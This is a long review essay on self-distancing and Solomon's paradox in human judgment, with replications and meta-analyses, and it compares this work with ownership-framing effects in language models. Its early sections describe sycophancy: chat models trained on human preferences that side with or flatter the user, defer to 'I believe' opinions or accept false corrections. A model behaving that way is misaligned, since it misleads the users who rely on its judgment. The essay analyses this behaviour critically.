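# Self-distancing in human judgment and its counterparts in language model training

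## What self-distancing is and how it could apply to a language model

Self-distancing is thinking about one's own situation as an outside observer would. For example, someone who has fallen out with her sister might ask herself what a stranger would make of the argument. Psychologists study the practice because people tend to reason more wisely about other people's social problems than about their own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named this pattern after the biblical king, who gave others good counsel but ran his own life badly. Self-distancing appears to reduce the difference.

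Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to show a similar sensitivity. Their answers change with ownership framing, meaning whether a prompt presents a belief, a dispute or a piece of work as the user's, a third party's or the model's own. Researchers have tried to remove this effect by rewriting prompts and by further training. What we can learn about models from the human findings depends on how alike the two cases are, and they differ in a basic way, in who owns the problem.

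### The terms from psychology

Powers and LaBar, in *Regulating emotion through distancing*, give the example of a person hurt by a co-worker's criticism. She can distance herself by imagining how a neutral observer would see the incident. She can also tell herself that the co-worker meant to help, which Powers and LaBar class as reinterpretation because it changes the meaning of the event but not her viewpoint.

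In self-immersion, the opposite of self-distancing, a person relives the event in the first person. Most experiments use it as the comparison condition. It is also close to what people do without instruction, at least in North America, so a gain over self-immersion is roughly a gain over what they would normally do.

In distanced self-talk, also called illeism, people distance themselves by referring to themselves by name or as "he", "she" or "you". Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021), in *Training for Wisdom*, told diary writers that someone called Chris might write "Chris thinks" and "Chris feels", while the comparison group wrote "I think" and "I feel". Two studies in *Self-talk as a regulatory mechanism* (2014) found that this change of wording increases self-distancing. One explanation, from *Third-person self-talk facilitates emotion regulation without engaging cognitive control*,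 is that hearing their own name prompts people to reflect on themselves much as they reflect on others.

Self-distancing can help or harm, depending on how people use it. Cova, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences*, point out that the main researchers in the field attribute its benefits to analyzing an experience from a distance, and that distancing can do harm when it becomes a habitual way of avoiding the subject. Distancing also doesn't guarantee fairness. Gainsburg, Sowden and colleagues (2022), in *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest*, found that people dividing money with a stranger kept slightly more of it when they used distanced self-talk. Adam Smith, by contrast, thought that people who saw themselves with "the eyes of a third person" would weigh their own interests more impartially.

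Most of the experiments on personal conflicts measure wise reasoning, a style of thinking in which a person admits the limits of what she knows, considers other people's views, expects circumstances to change and looks for compromise. Grossmann and Kross measured it mainly by questionnaire. For instance, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had considered the perspectives of the others involved, and judges counted how many different outcomes each participant could foresee. Grossmann and colleagues later had two raters, who did not know which group a writer belonged to, score written reflections on five themes. Neither method checks whether the participant reached the right conclusion, and a quarrel between lovers may not have one. Wise reasoning scores therefore do not measure accuracy, which many language model experiments report.

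Psychologists often explain why distance should help by using the theory that Trope and Liberman set out in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). Psychological distance is how far something is from the self in the here and now, and it has four dimensions: time, space, social distance and how hypothetical the thing is. Construal level is how abstractly a person represents the thing, and the theory holds that it rises with psychological distance. Powers and LaBar illustrate this with a dog. A person who imagines a dog in the same room pictures the colour and texture of its fur, while a person who imagines one across a large field pictures something with four legs and a tail. On this account, self-distancing should help people see the general features of their own quarrels without the irritating details.

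The evidence for that link is weak. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, using a questionnaire that detects whether people think of actions in terms of their purpose or their concrete steps. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour the theory.

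| Kind of distance | Original study | Calderon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | no direct original | 0.03 |
| Social | no direct original | −0.27 |

The social result was the opposite of what was predicted because the abstract and concrete answers also differed in how positive they sounded. Once the researchers controlled for that, the effect was 0.006. A published reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, argues that many participants were inattentive, some translations lost the intended meaning, and some manipulations were weak or confusing. It also reports a new replication that found an effect of distance in time. Those objections concern only one project. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference report, describes repeating 20 randomly selected studies from the same literature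 with larger samples, of which 19 failed to replicate.

This leaves the experiments on self-distancing without a secure explanation, but it does not refute them, because they compare instructions and outcomes and do not need the theory to be true. Even researchers who accept the theory disagree about whether abstract reflection on a bad experience helps. Cova and colleagues describe one school that considers it helpful when it is distanced, and a rival school that considers abstraction to be what turns reflection into harmful rumination. So it would be unwise to assume that a third-person prompt improves a language model's answer by making its "thinking" more abstract.

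### How a chat model is trained, and why it may learn to agree

A developer usually builds a chat model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make it better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet a reliable assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples that pair a prompt x with a good answer y, adjusting the parameters to make those answers more probable. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this goal as maximising the sum of log p(y | x) over all the examples, where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. The next stage is learning from human preferences. People pick the better of two answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chat model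 to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

That last stage can reward agreement, because a rater comparing two answers may favour the one that takes the user's side. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the reward model then learns to treat agreement with the user as a mark of quality, and the chat model learns to supply it. This produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy do increase after preference training, but calls the evidence on causes mostly observational. Preference training may also not be the only cause. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), some models that had already been through such training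 agreed with users even more when given a stored profile of the user.

### One quarrel in three versions

Suppose two colleagues, Nadia and Owen, disagree over credit for a report. A prompt can present their dispute to a model in at least three ways.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| The user's quarrel | I gathered the data for a report and wrote the first draft. My colleague Owen replaced the analysis chapter with his own. Owen's name comes first on the cover. Whose name should come first? |
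| The strangers' quarrel | Nadia gathered the data for a report and wrote the first draft. Her colleague Owen replaced the analysis chapter with his own. Owen's name comes first on the cover. Whose name should come first? |
| The model's own work | Nadia gathered the data for a report and wrote the first draft. Her colleague Owen replaced the analysis chapter with one that you wrote for him. Owen's name comes first on the cover. Whose name should come first? |

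A sycophantic model might favour Nadia when she is the user and Owen when she is a stranger. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one in conversations about personal conflicts. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was much less likely to prompt the user to consider that person's perspective. So even if a model's verdict stayed the same, it might leave Owen out of its answer when Nadia is the user.

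The opposite of such a shift is framing-invariant judgment, which stays the same when only the framing changes and the relevant facts do not. Mathematicians call a property like this an invariance and write it as

f(g(x)) = f(x).

Here x is a prompt, f(x) is the model's judgment on it, and g is a change to the prompt that alters only whose problem it is. The condition is that the model gives the same judgment after this change. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a failure to meet this kind of condition.

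The condition applies to an answer's meaning, not its wording. "Your name should come first" in the user's quarrel and "Nadia's name should come first" in the strangers' quarrel express the same judgment, and the pronoun should change. If f stood for the literal text, the right condition would be equivariance, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ makes the matching change to the answer. A model can give different answers to the same prompt on different tries, so a fair test compares how often each verdict appears for each version of the prompt. A model that always sided with Owen would pass this test, so passing does not show that a model's judgments are correct.

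The word "only" in the definition of g is hard to satisfy. The prompts about the user's quarrel and the strangers' quarrel differ in little except the pronouns. The prompt about the model's own work also changes a fact that affects Owen's claim to credit, because he no longer wrote the chapter himself. A clean comparison would need a fourth prompt in which another AI system wrote the chapter for him.

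Pres and colleagues observe that the example-based and reward-based goals used in ordinary training both score each prompt separately. Ordinary training therefore doesn't compare a model's answer to Nadia with its answer about Nadia. Consistency training adds this comparison by training a model to behave alike on different versions of one prompt.

### Who owns the problem

In the human experiments, people reason about their own problems. Grossmann and Kross asked students to imagine that their partner had been unfaithful and then to reason about what would happen next. The students had a personal stake, and self-distancing was supposed to reduce its effect on their reasoning.

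A model advising a user about her quarrel is in a different position, because the problem is Nadia's and not the model's. The model is an outsider to both her quarrel and the strangers' quarrel, and humans reason comparatively well about other people's problems. Solomon's paradox therefore gives no reason to expect the model to judge the two differently. If the verdict still shifts, self-involvement is a poor explanation, and a trained tendency to please the user is a better one. The nearest human counterpart would be a consultant who tells a client what the client hopes to hear.

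*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models defer more to a mistaken opinion introduced by "I believe" than to one introduced by "they believe". The wording resembles the contrast between "I feel" and "Chris feels" in a diary experiment, but "I" in the diary is the person doing the reasoning, while "I" in the prompt is the user. Moving to the third person may therefore help in both cases for unrelated reasons. It gives the diary writer some distance from her own interests, while in the prompt it means the opinion no longer belongs to the user, whom the model might otherwise flatter.

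A model judging its own work is a closer match to the human experiments, because the system doing the reasoning also has something to defend, if a model can be said to defend anything. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) comes near this case. It gave models a puzzle, a flawed answer labelled as "your solution" and a correct solution by a human, and asked them to find the errors. The models generally admitted the mistake, and three of them located it and justified the correct solution more than 80% of the time. When the experimenters swapped the labels, so that the correct human solution appeared as the model's and the flawed one as correct, the models very often accepted the false correction. This looks more like deference to the word "correct" than self-defence, but the study can't settle the question because it had no condition in which the same flawed answer belonged to someone else.

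One way to apply the human research to language models does not depend on whose problem it is. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) treats wisdom as a set of strategies, including intellectual humility and perspective-taking, that a machine could in principle use on anyone's problem. It argues that current AI is weak at managing these strategies and suggests ways to measure and train them. The proposal concerns the style of reasoning and makes no prediction about whether a model's answer to Nadia should differ from its answer about her.

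### Three things called "third person"

The phrase "third person" causes much of the confusion in comparing the two literatures, because it can mean describing oneself from outside, judging somebody else, or rewriting a prompt.

Grossmann and Kross's design shows that describing oneself from outside is distinct from judging somebody else. They independently varied whose problem a participant considered and which perspective the participant took. Some participants reasoned about their own problem using their own names. Others reasoned about a friend's problem in the first person, imagining themselves in the friend's place and asking "Why am I feeling this way?"

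A prompt can be rewritten without anyone changing perspective. A user, an experimenter or a piece of software replaces "I" with "Nadia" before the model receives the text, so the user's quarrel reads exactly like a quarrel between strangers. This differs from distanced self-talk, which changes a person's viewpoint but not their knowledge of whose problem it is. A woman who writes "Nadia is angry" in her diary still knows that she is Nadia, whereas a model that receives the rewritten prompt can't tell that Nadia is the user unless something else in the conversation reveals it. Instructing the model to consider the matter as an outsider would, while leaving the user's "I" in place, preserves more of the human technique, though the problem is still not the model's. In a true counterpart of distanced self-talk, the model would refer to itself by name while assessing a chapter that it knew it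 had written.

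## Reasoning about one's own problems and other people's

Grossmann and Kross concluded from three experiments that people reason more wisely about a friend's problems than about their own, a pattern called Solomon's paradox, and that self-distancing eliminates the difference. Later studies mostly support the first conclusion, although they find a much smaller difference. The second conclusion is less certain. Self-distancing improved people's reasoning about their own problems, but the experiments can't show that it eliminated the difference.

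### The unfaithful partner

In Study 1, 104 University of Michigan students in romantic relationships listened to recorded instructions. About half imagined their partner admitting to sex with one of their close friends. The others imagined this happening to their best friend. Everyone thought for a few minutes about how the relationship would develop, then answered one question on each of four aspects of wise reasoning.

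| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Limits of one's knowledge | How important is more information about the circumstances? |
| Compromise | "How important is it for you to try to search for compromise?" |
| Other people's perspectives | How much did you consider the other people's perspectives? |
| Change | How many different outcomes do you see? |

The first three questions used a seven-point scale. For the last, students listed about three outcomes on average.

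Grossmann and Kross then combined the four answers by principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum on which people differ most. If z₁ to z₄ are a student's answers, each converted to standard deviations from the average, the composite is

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄.

The method chooses the weights w to make the scores vary as much as possible, while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. The software then rescales the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 0.5 therefore means that a participant scored half a standard deviation above the average in the same study. It doesn't measure how wise the participant is in absolute terms. The composite captured 42% of the variation in the answers, so the four aspects tended to rise and fall together, but only loosely.

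Students who thought about a friend's relationship averaged 0.49, and those who thought about their own averaged −0.51. The researchers report a partial eta squared of .25, which here means that the difference between the two groups accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores. This corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 1.1, or a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations.

Study 2 used the same scenario with 120 students and also varied their perspective by having them think for a minute using either "I" (immersed) or a name (distanced). Study 3 repeated the design online with 469 American adults, 267 aged 20 to 40 and 202 aged 60 to 80. Its scenario was a betrayal involving friends or family, which the researchers expected to mean more to the older group. The table gives partial eta squared for each comparison.

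| Comparison | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Other person's problem against own problem, immersed | .12 | .05 |
| Own problem, distanced against immersed | .06 | .015 |
| Other person's problem, distanced against immersed | .003 (not significant) | .018 |
| Other person's problem against own problem, distanced | .004 (not significant) | .007 (p = .071) |

In both studies, people who thought about their own problem in the first person scored lowest. Frank and MacDonald (2018), who re-analysed the data from Study 2, put that group's average at about −0.58, compared with about 0.15 for one's own problem at a distance, 0.20 for a friend's problem in the first person and 0.35 for a friend's problem at a distance. Students who said "I" while imagining themselves as the friend did much better than students who said "I" about themselves. First-person wording therefore seems to go with poorer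 reasoning mainly when the problem is one's own.

It is less clear whether extra distance helps with someone else's problem. Study 2 detected no difference, and the difference in Study 3 was significant only among the younger adults. Two small experiments on giving advice also found no benefit. In *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising*, 52 people felt further from a problem when they gave advice in the third person than in the second, but their wisdom scores did not differ significantly. *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising* reports the same pattern among 51 people. Samples this small could easily miss a small benefit.

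In Study 3, older and younger people scored almost the same as each other, both on their own problems and on those of a friend or relative. Earlier research had found that older people reason more wisely than younger people about strangers' conflicts. The gap between the two kinds of problem was also about as large in each age group, and self-distancing helped both groups about equally.

### Whether distancing closes the gap

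The word "eliminates" in the subtitle of Grossmann and Kross's article is based on the last row of the table, where students who distanced themselves from their own problem did not differ significantly from those who considered a friend's. That result is weak evidence that there is no difference, especially with only 26 students reasoning about their own problem from a distance. In the larger Study 3, the remaining gap was close to the usual threshold for significance, and the article describes the asymmetry there as reduced to a marginal level.

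The researchers also pooled this comparison across the student, younger-adult and older-adult samples. The estimated gap was d = 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.28. That interval is compatible with no gap, with a remaining gap as large as the original one in Study 1, or with a large advantage for people who distanced themselves. To support a claim of equality, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a gap counts as negligible and then show that the whole interval lies inside that limit, and this interval is far too wide for that.

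The data do support an improvement from self-distancing. In Study 2, it raised the average score on one's own problem by about 0.7 standard deviations, most of the way to the scores for a friend's problem. The improvement in Study 3 was smaller but still statistically significant. Participants in Study 3 may not have followed the instruction as well, since those told to distance themselves showed only a trend towards using more third-person pronouns when they wrote about their thoughts.

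Frank and MacDonald tried to reproduce the published numbers for Study 2 from the raw data. At first they could not rebuild the composite, because they could not identify one of its variables and the article did not explain how it had handled missing answers. The original researchers supplied the variable and explained that five participants with no usable answer on future outcomes had been left out of the composite, apparently by mistake. A colleague reproduced every published value with the original analysis code, although Frank and MacDonald's own code did not match some of them. They judged that none of this affected the article's conclusions. Their work shows that the analysis is broadly sound, but it used the same 120 students and so can't show whether the effect would appear again.

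### Jobs and elections

Two earlier experiments tested self-distancing on problems participants actually faced. In *Boosting wisdom*, Kross and Grossmann (2012) first studied 57 students and recent graduates who had failed to find work during a recession. Participants talked aloud about how the economy would affect their careers, imagining events either through their own eyes or as a distant observer. Those who took the observer's view were more likely to acknowledge the limits of their knowledge and to expect circumstances to change.

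In the second experiment, run in the three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, 54 strongly liberal or strongly conservative students reasoned about how two political issues would develop if the candidate they opposed won. Half reasoned as an American living in the United States, and half as an Icelander living in Iceland. The Iceland group again scored higher on both aspects of wise reasoning, and afterwards they described their own politics as slightly less extreme. More of them also signed up for a bipartisan discussion group, though the numbers were small (eight of 25, against three of 29).

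Participants in both experiments felt worse afterwards whichever perspective they took, so a better mood does not explain the benefit of distance. The experiments also show that the benefit isn't limited to quarrels between lovers or friends. However, they do not test Solomon's paradox, because nobody reasoned about another person's career. They also do not isolate the effect of pronouns, because living in Iceland changes a person's stake in American politics as well as their point of view. In *A Heart and A Mind*, Grossmann, Sahdra and Ciarrochi (2016) gave 150 Australian adults the pronoun instruction for social issues such as education funding and climate change. They found limited evidence that it directly raised wise reasoning. Its benefit seemed to depend on how much a person's resting heart rate varied. Greater variability correlated with wiser reasoning among people who distanced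 themselves (.26) but not among people who immersed themselves (−.04).

### A smaller gap in later studies

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2014 experiments, using the same scenarios and questions with new participants. The closest tests are conceptual replications, which examine the same idea by a different method. Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom in Virtue*, asked people to recall a close relationship that was going badly, either their own or a friend's. Participants described the conflict, imagined it getting worse and then rated the usefulness of various strategies for resolving it, such as looking for a compromise or considering that the other person might be right. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, and Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, used much the same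 procedure. The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

| Study | Participants | Own conflict | Friend's conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues, Study 1 | 267 students | 3.70 | 3.99 |
| Huynh and colleagues, Study 2 | 356 Americans | 3.79 | 3.85 |
| Xu and colleagues | 399 adults online | 3.50 | 3.73 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Study 1 | 239 Americans | 3.58 | 3.74 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Study 1 | 230 Chinese | 3.92 | 3.97 |
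| Cheng and colleagues, Study 2 | 189 Americans | 3.55 | 3.80 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Study 2 | 189 Chinese | 4.00 | 4.03 |

The friend's conflict scores higher in every row, but always by less than a third of a point. Huynh and colleagues registered the design and analysis of their second study in advance, which left less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. That study found one of the smallest gaps in the table, and the gap was not statistically significant (p = .099). The two conflicts differed on only two of the five kinds of strategy, intellectual humility and taking an outsider's view. On considering other people's perspectives, they scored 3.90 and 3.91. Every participant rated both conflicts, always starting with their own, so anyone who remembered their first ratings and tried to be consistent would have narrowed the gap.

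Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, combined 20 samples from six articles in a meta-analysis. The average gap was d = 0.317, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.209 to 0.424. (The abstract gives the interval as 0.828 to 0.852, which must be a misprint because it doesn't contain the estimate.) When any one sample was left out, the average stayed between 0.280 and 0.334.

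If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.317 means that a randomly chosen person who has reasoned about a friend's conflict will score higher than a randomly chosen person who has reasoned about their own about 59% of the time. With the gap in the original Study 1, it would be about 79%. The smaller gap is the better human benchmark for the shifts seen in language models.

Even that figure may be too high. In the meta-analysis, the average gap was 0.475 in samples of fewer than 100 people and 0.222 in larger ones. Such a difference would appear if small studies tended to be published only when they found a large gap. Lin and colleagues did not test for publication bias because they judged six articles too few for a useful test, so the average is not corrected for unpublished null results.

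The gap varied even more by questionnaire. It averaged 0.610 in samples that answered the original wise-reasoning questions and 0.225 in those that used the longer, 21-item Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. But only five samples used the original questions, and four of them came from Grossmann and Kross's own experiments, which, unlike most of the others, used imagined betrayals instead of remembered conflicts. We therefore can't tell whether the questions, the scenarios or something else about those experiments produced the larger gap. Xu and colleagues suspect the questions, noting that the effect in the original experiments fell from .25 to .12 and then .05 once the questionnaire grew longer. But Study 3 also changed the scenario and the kind of participant, so the drop doesn't establish that the questionnaire was responsible.

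### Culture and mood

Most Chinese samples in these studies show a smaller gap than the American ones. A plausible reason is that the "other person" is usually a close friend, and in a culture where people think of close friends and family almost as part of themselves, a friend's quarrel may offer little distance. Cheng and colleagues tested this idea in three studies with 1,168 participants in all.

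Their results don't establish a cultural difference. In Study 1 the gap was significant among Americans but not among Chinese participants, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ in size. The appropriate test is the interaction between culture and type of conflict, which was not significant (p = .33). Study 2 produced a similar pattern of averages, but the article doesn't report this test for it. Lin and colleagues had reached a similar result with the earlier literature, where the average gap was 0.400 in Western samples and 0.257 in Eastern ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .234).

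Comparing the two countries is also difficult because Cheng and colleagues found that their questionnaire worked only partly the same way in both. A Chinese and an American participant who reasoned equally wisely might rate some items differently. This matters most for the finding that Chinese participants scored higher overall, which the researchers treat with caution.

Their third study concerned awe, the feeling of smallness that people may have in front of a mountain range. They asked 321 Chinese adults to recall either an awe-inspiring experience or an ordinary one before considering a conflict. After an ordinary memory, participants rated wise strategies about equally useful for their own conflict (4.05) and a friend's (4.02). After an awe-inspiring memory, the ratings were 3.97 for their own conflict and 4.16 for a friend's. Awe thus helped with a friend's conflict and created a gap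 between the two, which fits poorly with the usual explanation of Solomon's paradox. If awe draws attention away from the self, it should help most with one's own conflicts, where self-involvement is supposed to impair reasoning.

Xu and colleagues examined whether mood and self-transcendence, a sense of connection to something larger than oneself, could explain the gap in wise reasoning. People who recalled their own conflict reported slightly less positive feeling than those who recalled a friend's (2.99 against 3.17 on a five-point scale) and slightly less self-transcendence (2.94 against 3.03 on a four-point scale). Negative feelings such as anger did not differ between the groups. In a statistical model, the differences in positive feeling and self-transcendence together accounted for about a third of the gap.

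Even that third may overstate their role. The experiment manipulated whose conflict people recalled but not their mood, so the link between mood and reasoning is only a correlation. Participants also seem to have filled in the wise-reasoning scale before the scales for mood and self-transcendence, so rating compromise and humility as useless might have made someone feel gloomier.

Huynh and colleagues looked at people's motives. In their first study, participants who cared most about goals such as contributing to others rated wise strategies nearly as highly for their own conflicts as for a friend's, with no significant difference between the two. The second study found a similar pattern, but a published correction changed that result from significant to non-significant (p = .067).

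### What the scores measure

All these results depend on the scores being a measure of wisdom. One reason to doubt this is that the questions favor particular values. A student who sees no point in compromising with an unfaithful partner gets a lower score, although leaving might be the wise decision. A question added in Study 2 asked whether people should generally put the well-being of the relationship above their own interests. It may be easier to recommend that sacrifice to a friend than to accept it oneself, so the gap in scores may partly reflect a difference in generosity rather than wisdom.

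The questions about knowledge have a different problem, which is that people know much more about their own relationships than about their friends'. Someone who asks for more information about a friend's conflict may just be accurately reporting that they know less about it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this for recalled conflicts and suggest that unequal information may be an important reason for Solomon's paradox in daily life. Imagined scenarios reduce the problem by giving everyone the same few facts, but participants can still fill in the details of their own relationship more easily.

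The questions are also less closely related than a single score suggests. Study 3 had two questions on the limits of one's knowledge, one about the need for more information and the other about participants' certainty about their answers, and the correlation between them was only .04. Grossmann and Kross dropped the certainty question because it had little or no positive relation to the rest of the questionnaire, which left the composite without its most direct measure of whether people doubted their own conclusions.

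The later questionnaires are longer, but most of these studies used them to ask participants how useful each strategy would be, which is different from asking whether they would use it. A person who has already tried to compromise with her brother five times has good reason to rate compromise as useless in that quarrel, and she probably lacks such experience of her friend's quarrels. People's own conflicts also differed from their friends' conflicts. In the first study by Huynh and colleagues, 16% of people's own conflicts were with romantic partners, compared with 31% of their friends' conflicts. In the second, people considered their own conflicts more important.

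Some items are close to circular, such as those about seeing the conflict as an uninvolved person would, because someone thinking about a friend's quarrel is already uninvolved. Xu and colleagues still found the gap after removing the items on the outsider's view and on other people's perspectives, so those items can't fully explain it.

*The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* describes a distinction between general wisdom, which concerns life and people at large, and personal wisdom, which concerns oneself and shows in how people handle challenges in their own lives. Someone who scores well by writing thoughtfully about a friend's marriage has shown general wisdom. These experiments compare that with what people write or tick about their own marriage, which is at best a partial view of personal wisdom, because nobody had to live with the consequences of an answer.

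None of the studies of Solomon's paradox described here checked whether high scorers later resolved their conflicts better. The diary study by Grossmann and colleagues dealt with real conflicts from daily life, but it too measured wise reasoning. The closest thing to a behavioural result is in *Boosting wisdom*, where eleven people in total signed up for a group to discuss politics with the other side.

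## What third-person self-talk changes and whether practice lasts

Psychologists usually explain the benefits of distanced self-talk as a chain of steps. Suppose Nadia, still annoyed that Owen's name comes first on their report, writes "Nadia is angry" in her diary instead of "I am angry". People almost always use names for other people, so using her own may lead her to see herself somewhat as she would see someone else. She should then react less emotionally, consider the whole situation rather than just her own grievance, and reason more wisely about what to do.

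The early steps have better support than the later ones. When researchers randomly assign people to write "I" or their own name, they can attribute later differences in the groups' feelings or reasoning to the wording. But they can't tell from this whether calmer feelings caused the wiser reasoning. The wording might affect both separately, or people might calm down because they have thought the problem through. To test a middle step properly, researchers would have to change it directly, for example by calming some people without mentioning pronouns, and then check whether their reasoning improved.

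### Seeing oneself as someone else

Experiments support the first step, including the two studies in *Self-talk as a regulatory mechanism* and a later one in which 355 American adults wrote about an unresolved conflict with a partner, friend or relative. Afterwards, people who had used distanced self-talk reported picturing the conflict more from the outside, while those who had written "I" reported the opposite change. But the question came soon after the instruction, so some people may have given the answer the instruction suggested.

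Participants can less easily adjust their brain activity to an experimenter's expectations. In one study in *Third-person self-talk facilitates emotion regulation without engaging cognitive control*, 50 people recalled painful memories in a scanner and reflected on their feelings using either "I" or their own names. When they used their names, there was less activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is often active when people think about themselves. We'd expect this if they were thinking about themselves more the way they think about others. But we might also see it if they were just less absorbed in the memory, so the scans support this first step only indirectly.

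### How much calmer people feel

The same people rated their negative feelings after each memory on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 3.82 when they used "I" and 3.24 when they used their own names, a difference of about one standard deviation. Everyone used both wordings, which makes an experiment more sensitive but also makes its purpose easier to guess. The scan did not show the expected drop in activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional reactions.

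*Self-talk as a regulatory mechanism* tested the effect on people under social pressure, who had to make a good first impression in one study and give a speech in another. People who prepared without using "I" felt less distress in both, and observers rated their performance more highly. They also brooded less about the speech afterward. In two further studies, people who avoided "I" saw upcoming stressful events more as challenges and less as threats. The benefits did not depend on how socially anxious a person was. The paper's seven studies were fairly small, with 585 participants in total.

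*Does Distanced Self-Talk Facilitate Emotion Regulation* reports two larger experiments that tested whether distanced self-talk helps with intense negative experiences as well as mild ones. It reduced emotional reactions across that range, for both remembered and anticipated events. It also helped people who scored high on measures of emotional vulnerability.

A second study in the brain-activity article used scalp electrodes to measure the late positive potential, an electrical response that is usually larger for emotional pictures, in 29 students. They looked at neutral and unpleasant pictures while silently asking themselves what they were feeling, using either "I" or their own name. The response was larger for unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones when students used "I", but the difference was not significant when they used their name. According to the abstract, this reduction occurred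 within the first second, but the detailed results show no effect that early and a significant one between one and six seconds.

The researchers also measured a signal that tends to grow when people prepare to make an effort to control their emotions. The signal did not differ between the two wordings, so they concluded that distanced self-talk is relatively effortless. With a sample of 29, they could easily have missed a modest difference in effort.

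*An event-related potential investigation of distanced self-talk* (2022) reports a direct replication of the picture experiment. Each of its 67 participants used either distanced self-talk or detached reappraisal, a well-studied way of reinterpreting an upsetting picture. Distanced self-talk again reduced the late positive potential without increasing the effort signal. Detached reappraisal affected neither, so the researchers did not compare the two techniques directly. The lack of an effect from reappraisal suggests a problem with the method, which makes the self-talk result harder to interpret. The replication was also still small, since only some of the 67 participants used self-talk.

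Three meta-analyses give a better estimate of the effect's size. One covers studies of self-distancing and emotional responses. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (2022) covers psychological distance more generally. *The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults* (Murdoch, Chapman and colleagues, 2022) includes only experiments in which adults reflected on stressful events they had already experienced. The table gives Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. Positive numbers favour distance.

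| What the meta-analysis combined | Number of effects | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distancing and emotional responses, 48 studies | 102 | 0.26 |
| Psychological distance and emotional experience | 230 | 0.52 |
| Distanced against immersed reflection on past stressors, 25 experiments | 68 | 0.19 |

The first and third estimates are close, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.15 to 0.36 and 0.05 to 0.33). With an effect of 0.26, a randomly chosen person who takes a distanced view will react less emotionally than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 57% of the time. The second estimate is larger, probably because it covers different manipulations. The smaller figures are the better guide to distanced self-talk, but even they may be too high, because the meta-analysis of 48 studies found weaker effects when researchers changed only the pronouns than when people both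 pictured an event from outside and put their thoughts into words. Murdoch and colleagues considered the benefit uncertain because their evidence was of low quality, and they called for larger and better experiments.

*Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* also examined two kinds of emotion separately. Distance reduced basic emotions, such as anger and fear, by 0.64, but self-conscious emotions, such as guilt and shame, by only 0.29. Distancing may therefore give less relief to someone who feels guilty about wronging a friend than to someone who is angry at a friend for wronging her. Thinking abstractly reduced basic emotions by only 0.2 and did not significantly change self-conscious ones. This is another reason to doubt that distancing works by making thought more abstract, which is the explanation construal-level theory would suggest.

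### Where the calming effect fails to appear

Some of the larger experiments found little or no effect. In *Self-Talk and Self-Esteem*, Jones (2020) ran four experiments with 2,301 participants to test whether distanced self-talk changes how people feel about themselves. In the first, people who used it scored higher on implicit self-esteem, which a computer task measures through automatic associations between the self and good or bad words. The second experiment did not reproduce this. Across the experiments, distanced self-talk had no significant effect on implicit self-esteem (0.09 standard deviations) or self-reported self-esteem (0.005 standard deviations).

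The proposed chain does not require a change in self-esteem. But Jones also measured emotion in three of the experiments, and the pooled effect on emotional reactivity was only 0.08 standard deviations in favour of distancing, with a confidence interval from a benefit of 0.17 to a harm of 0.02. People who distanced themselves expected slightly more anxiety about the event, though this was not quite significant (p = .07). Distancing also did not lead people to view stressful events more as challenges than as threats, contrary to the earlier studies (pooled effect 0.01, about 1,850 participants).

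In one of these experiments, 331 students (after exclusions) each recalled three upsetting experiences. They pictured the first without writing about it, then wrote about the other two, once as "I" and once in the third person. Their emotional reactivity averaged 4.39 on a seven-point scale after picturing alone, 4.50 after third-person writing and 4.68 after first-person writing. Reactivity was significantly lower after third-person writing than after first-person writing, but not significantly different from reactivity without writing. The advantage of third-person writing may therefore have come from avoiding the extra upset of dwelling on a bad memory as "I". However, the condition without writing always came first, so the order may have affected this comparison. The third-person task was also harder to follow, with 37 students failing to write as instructed, compared with 5 in the first-person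 task.

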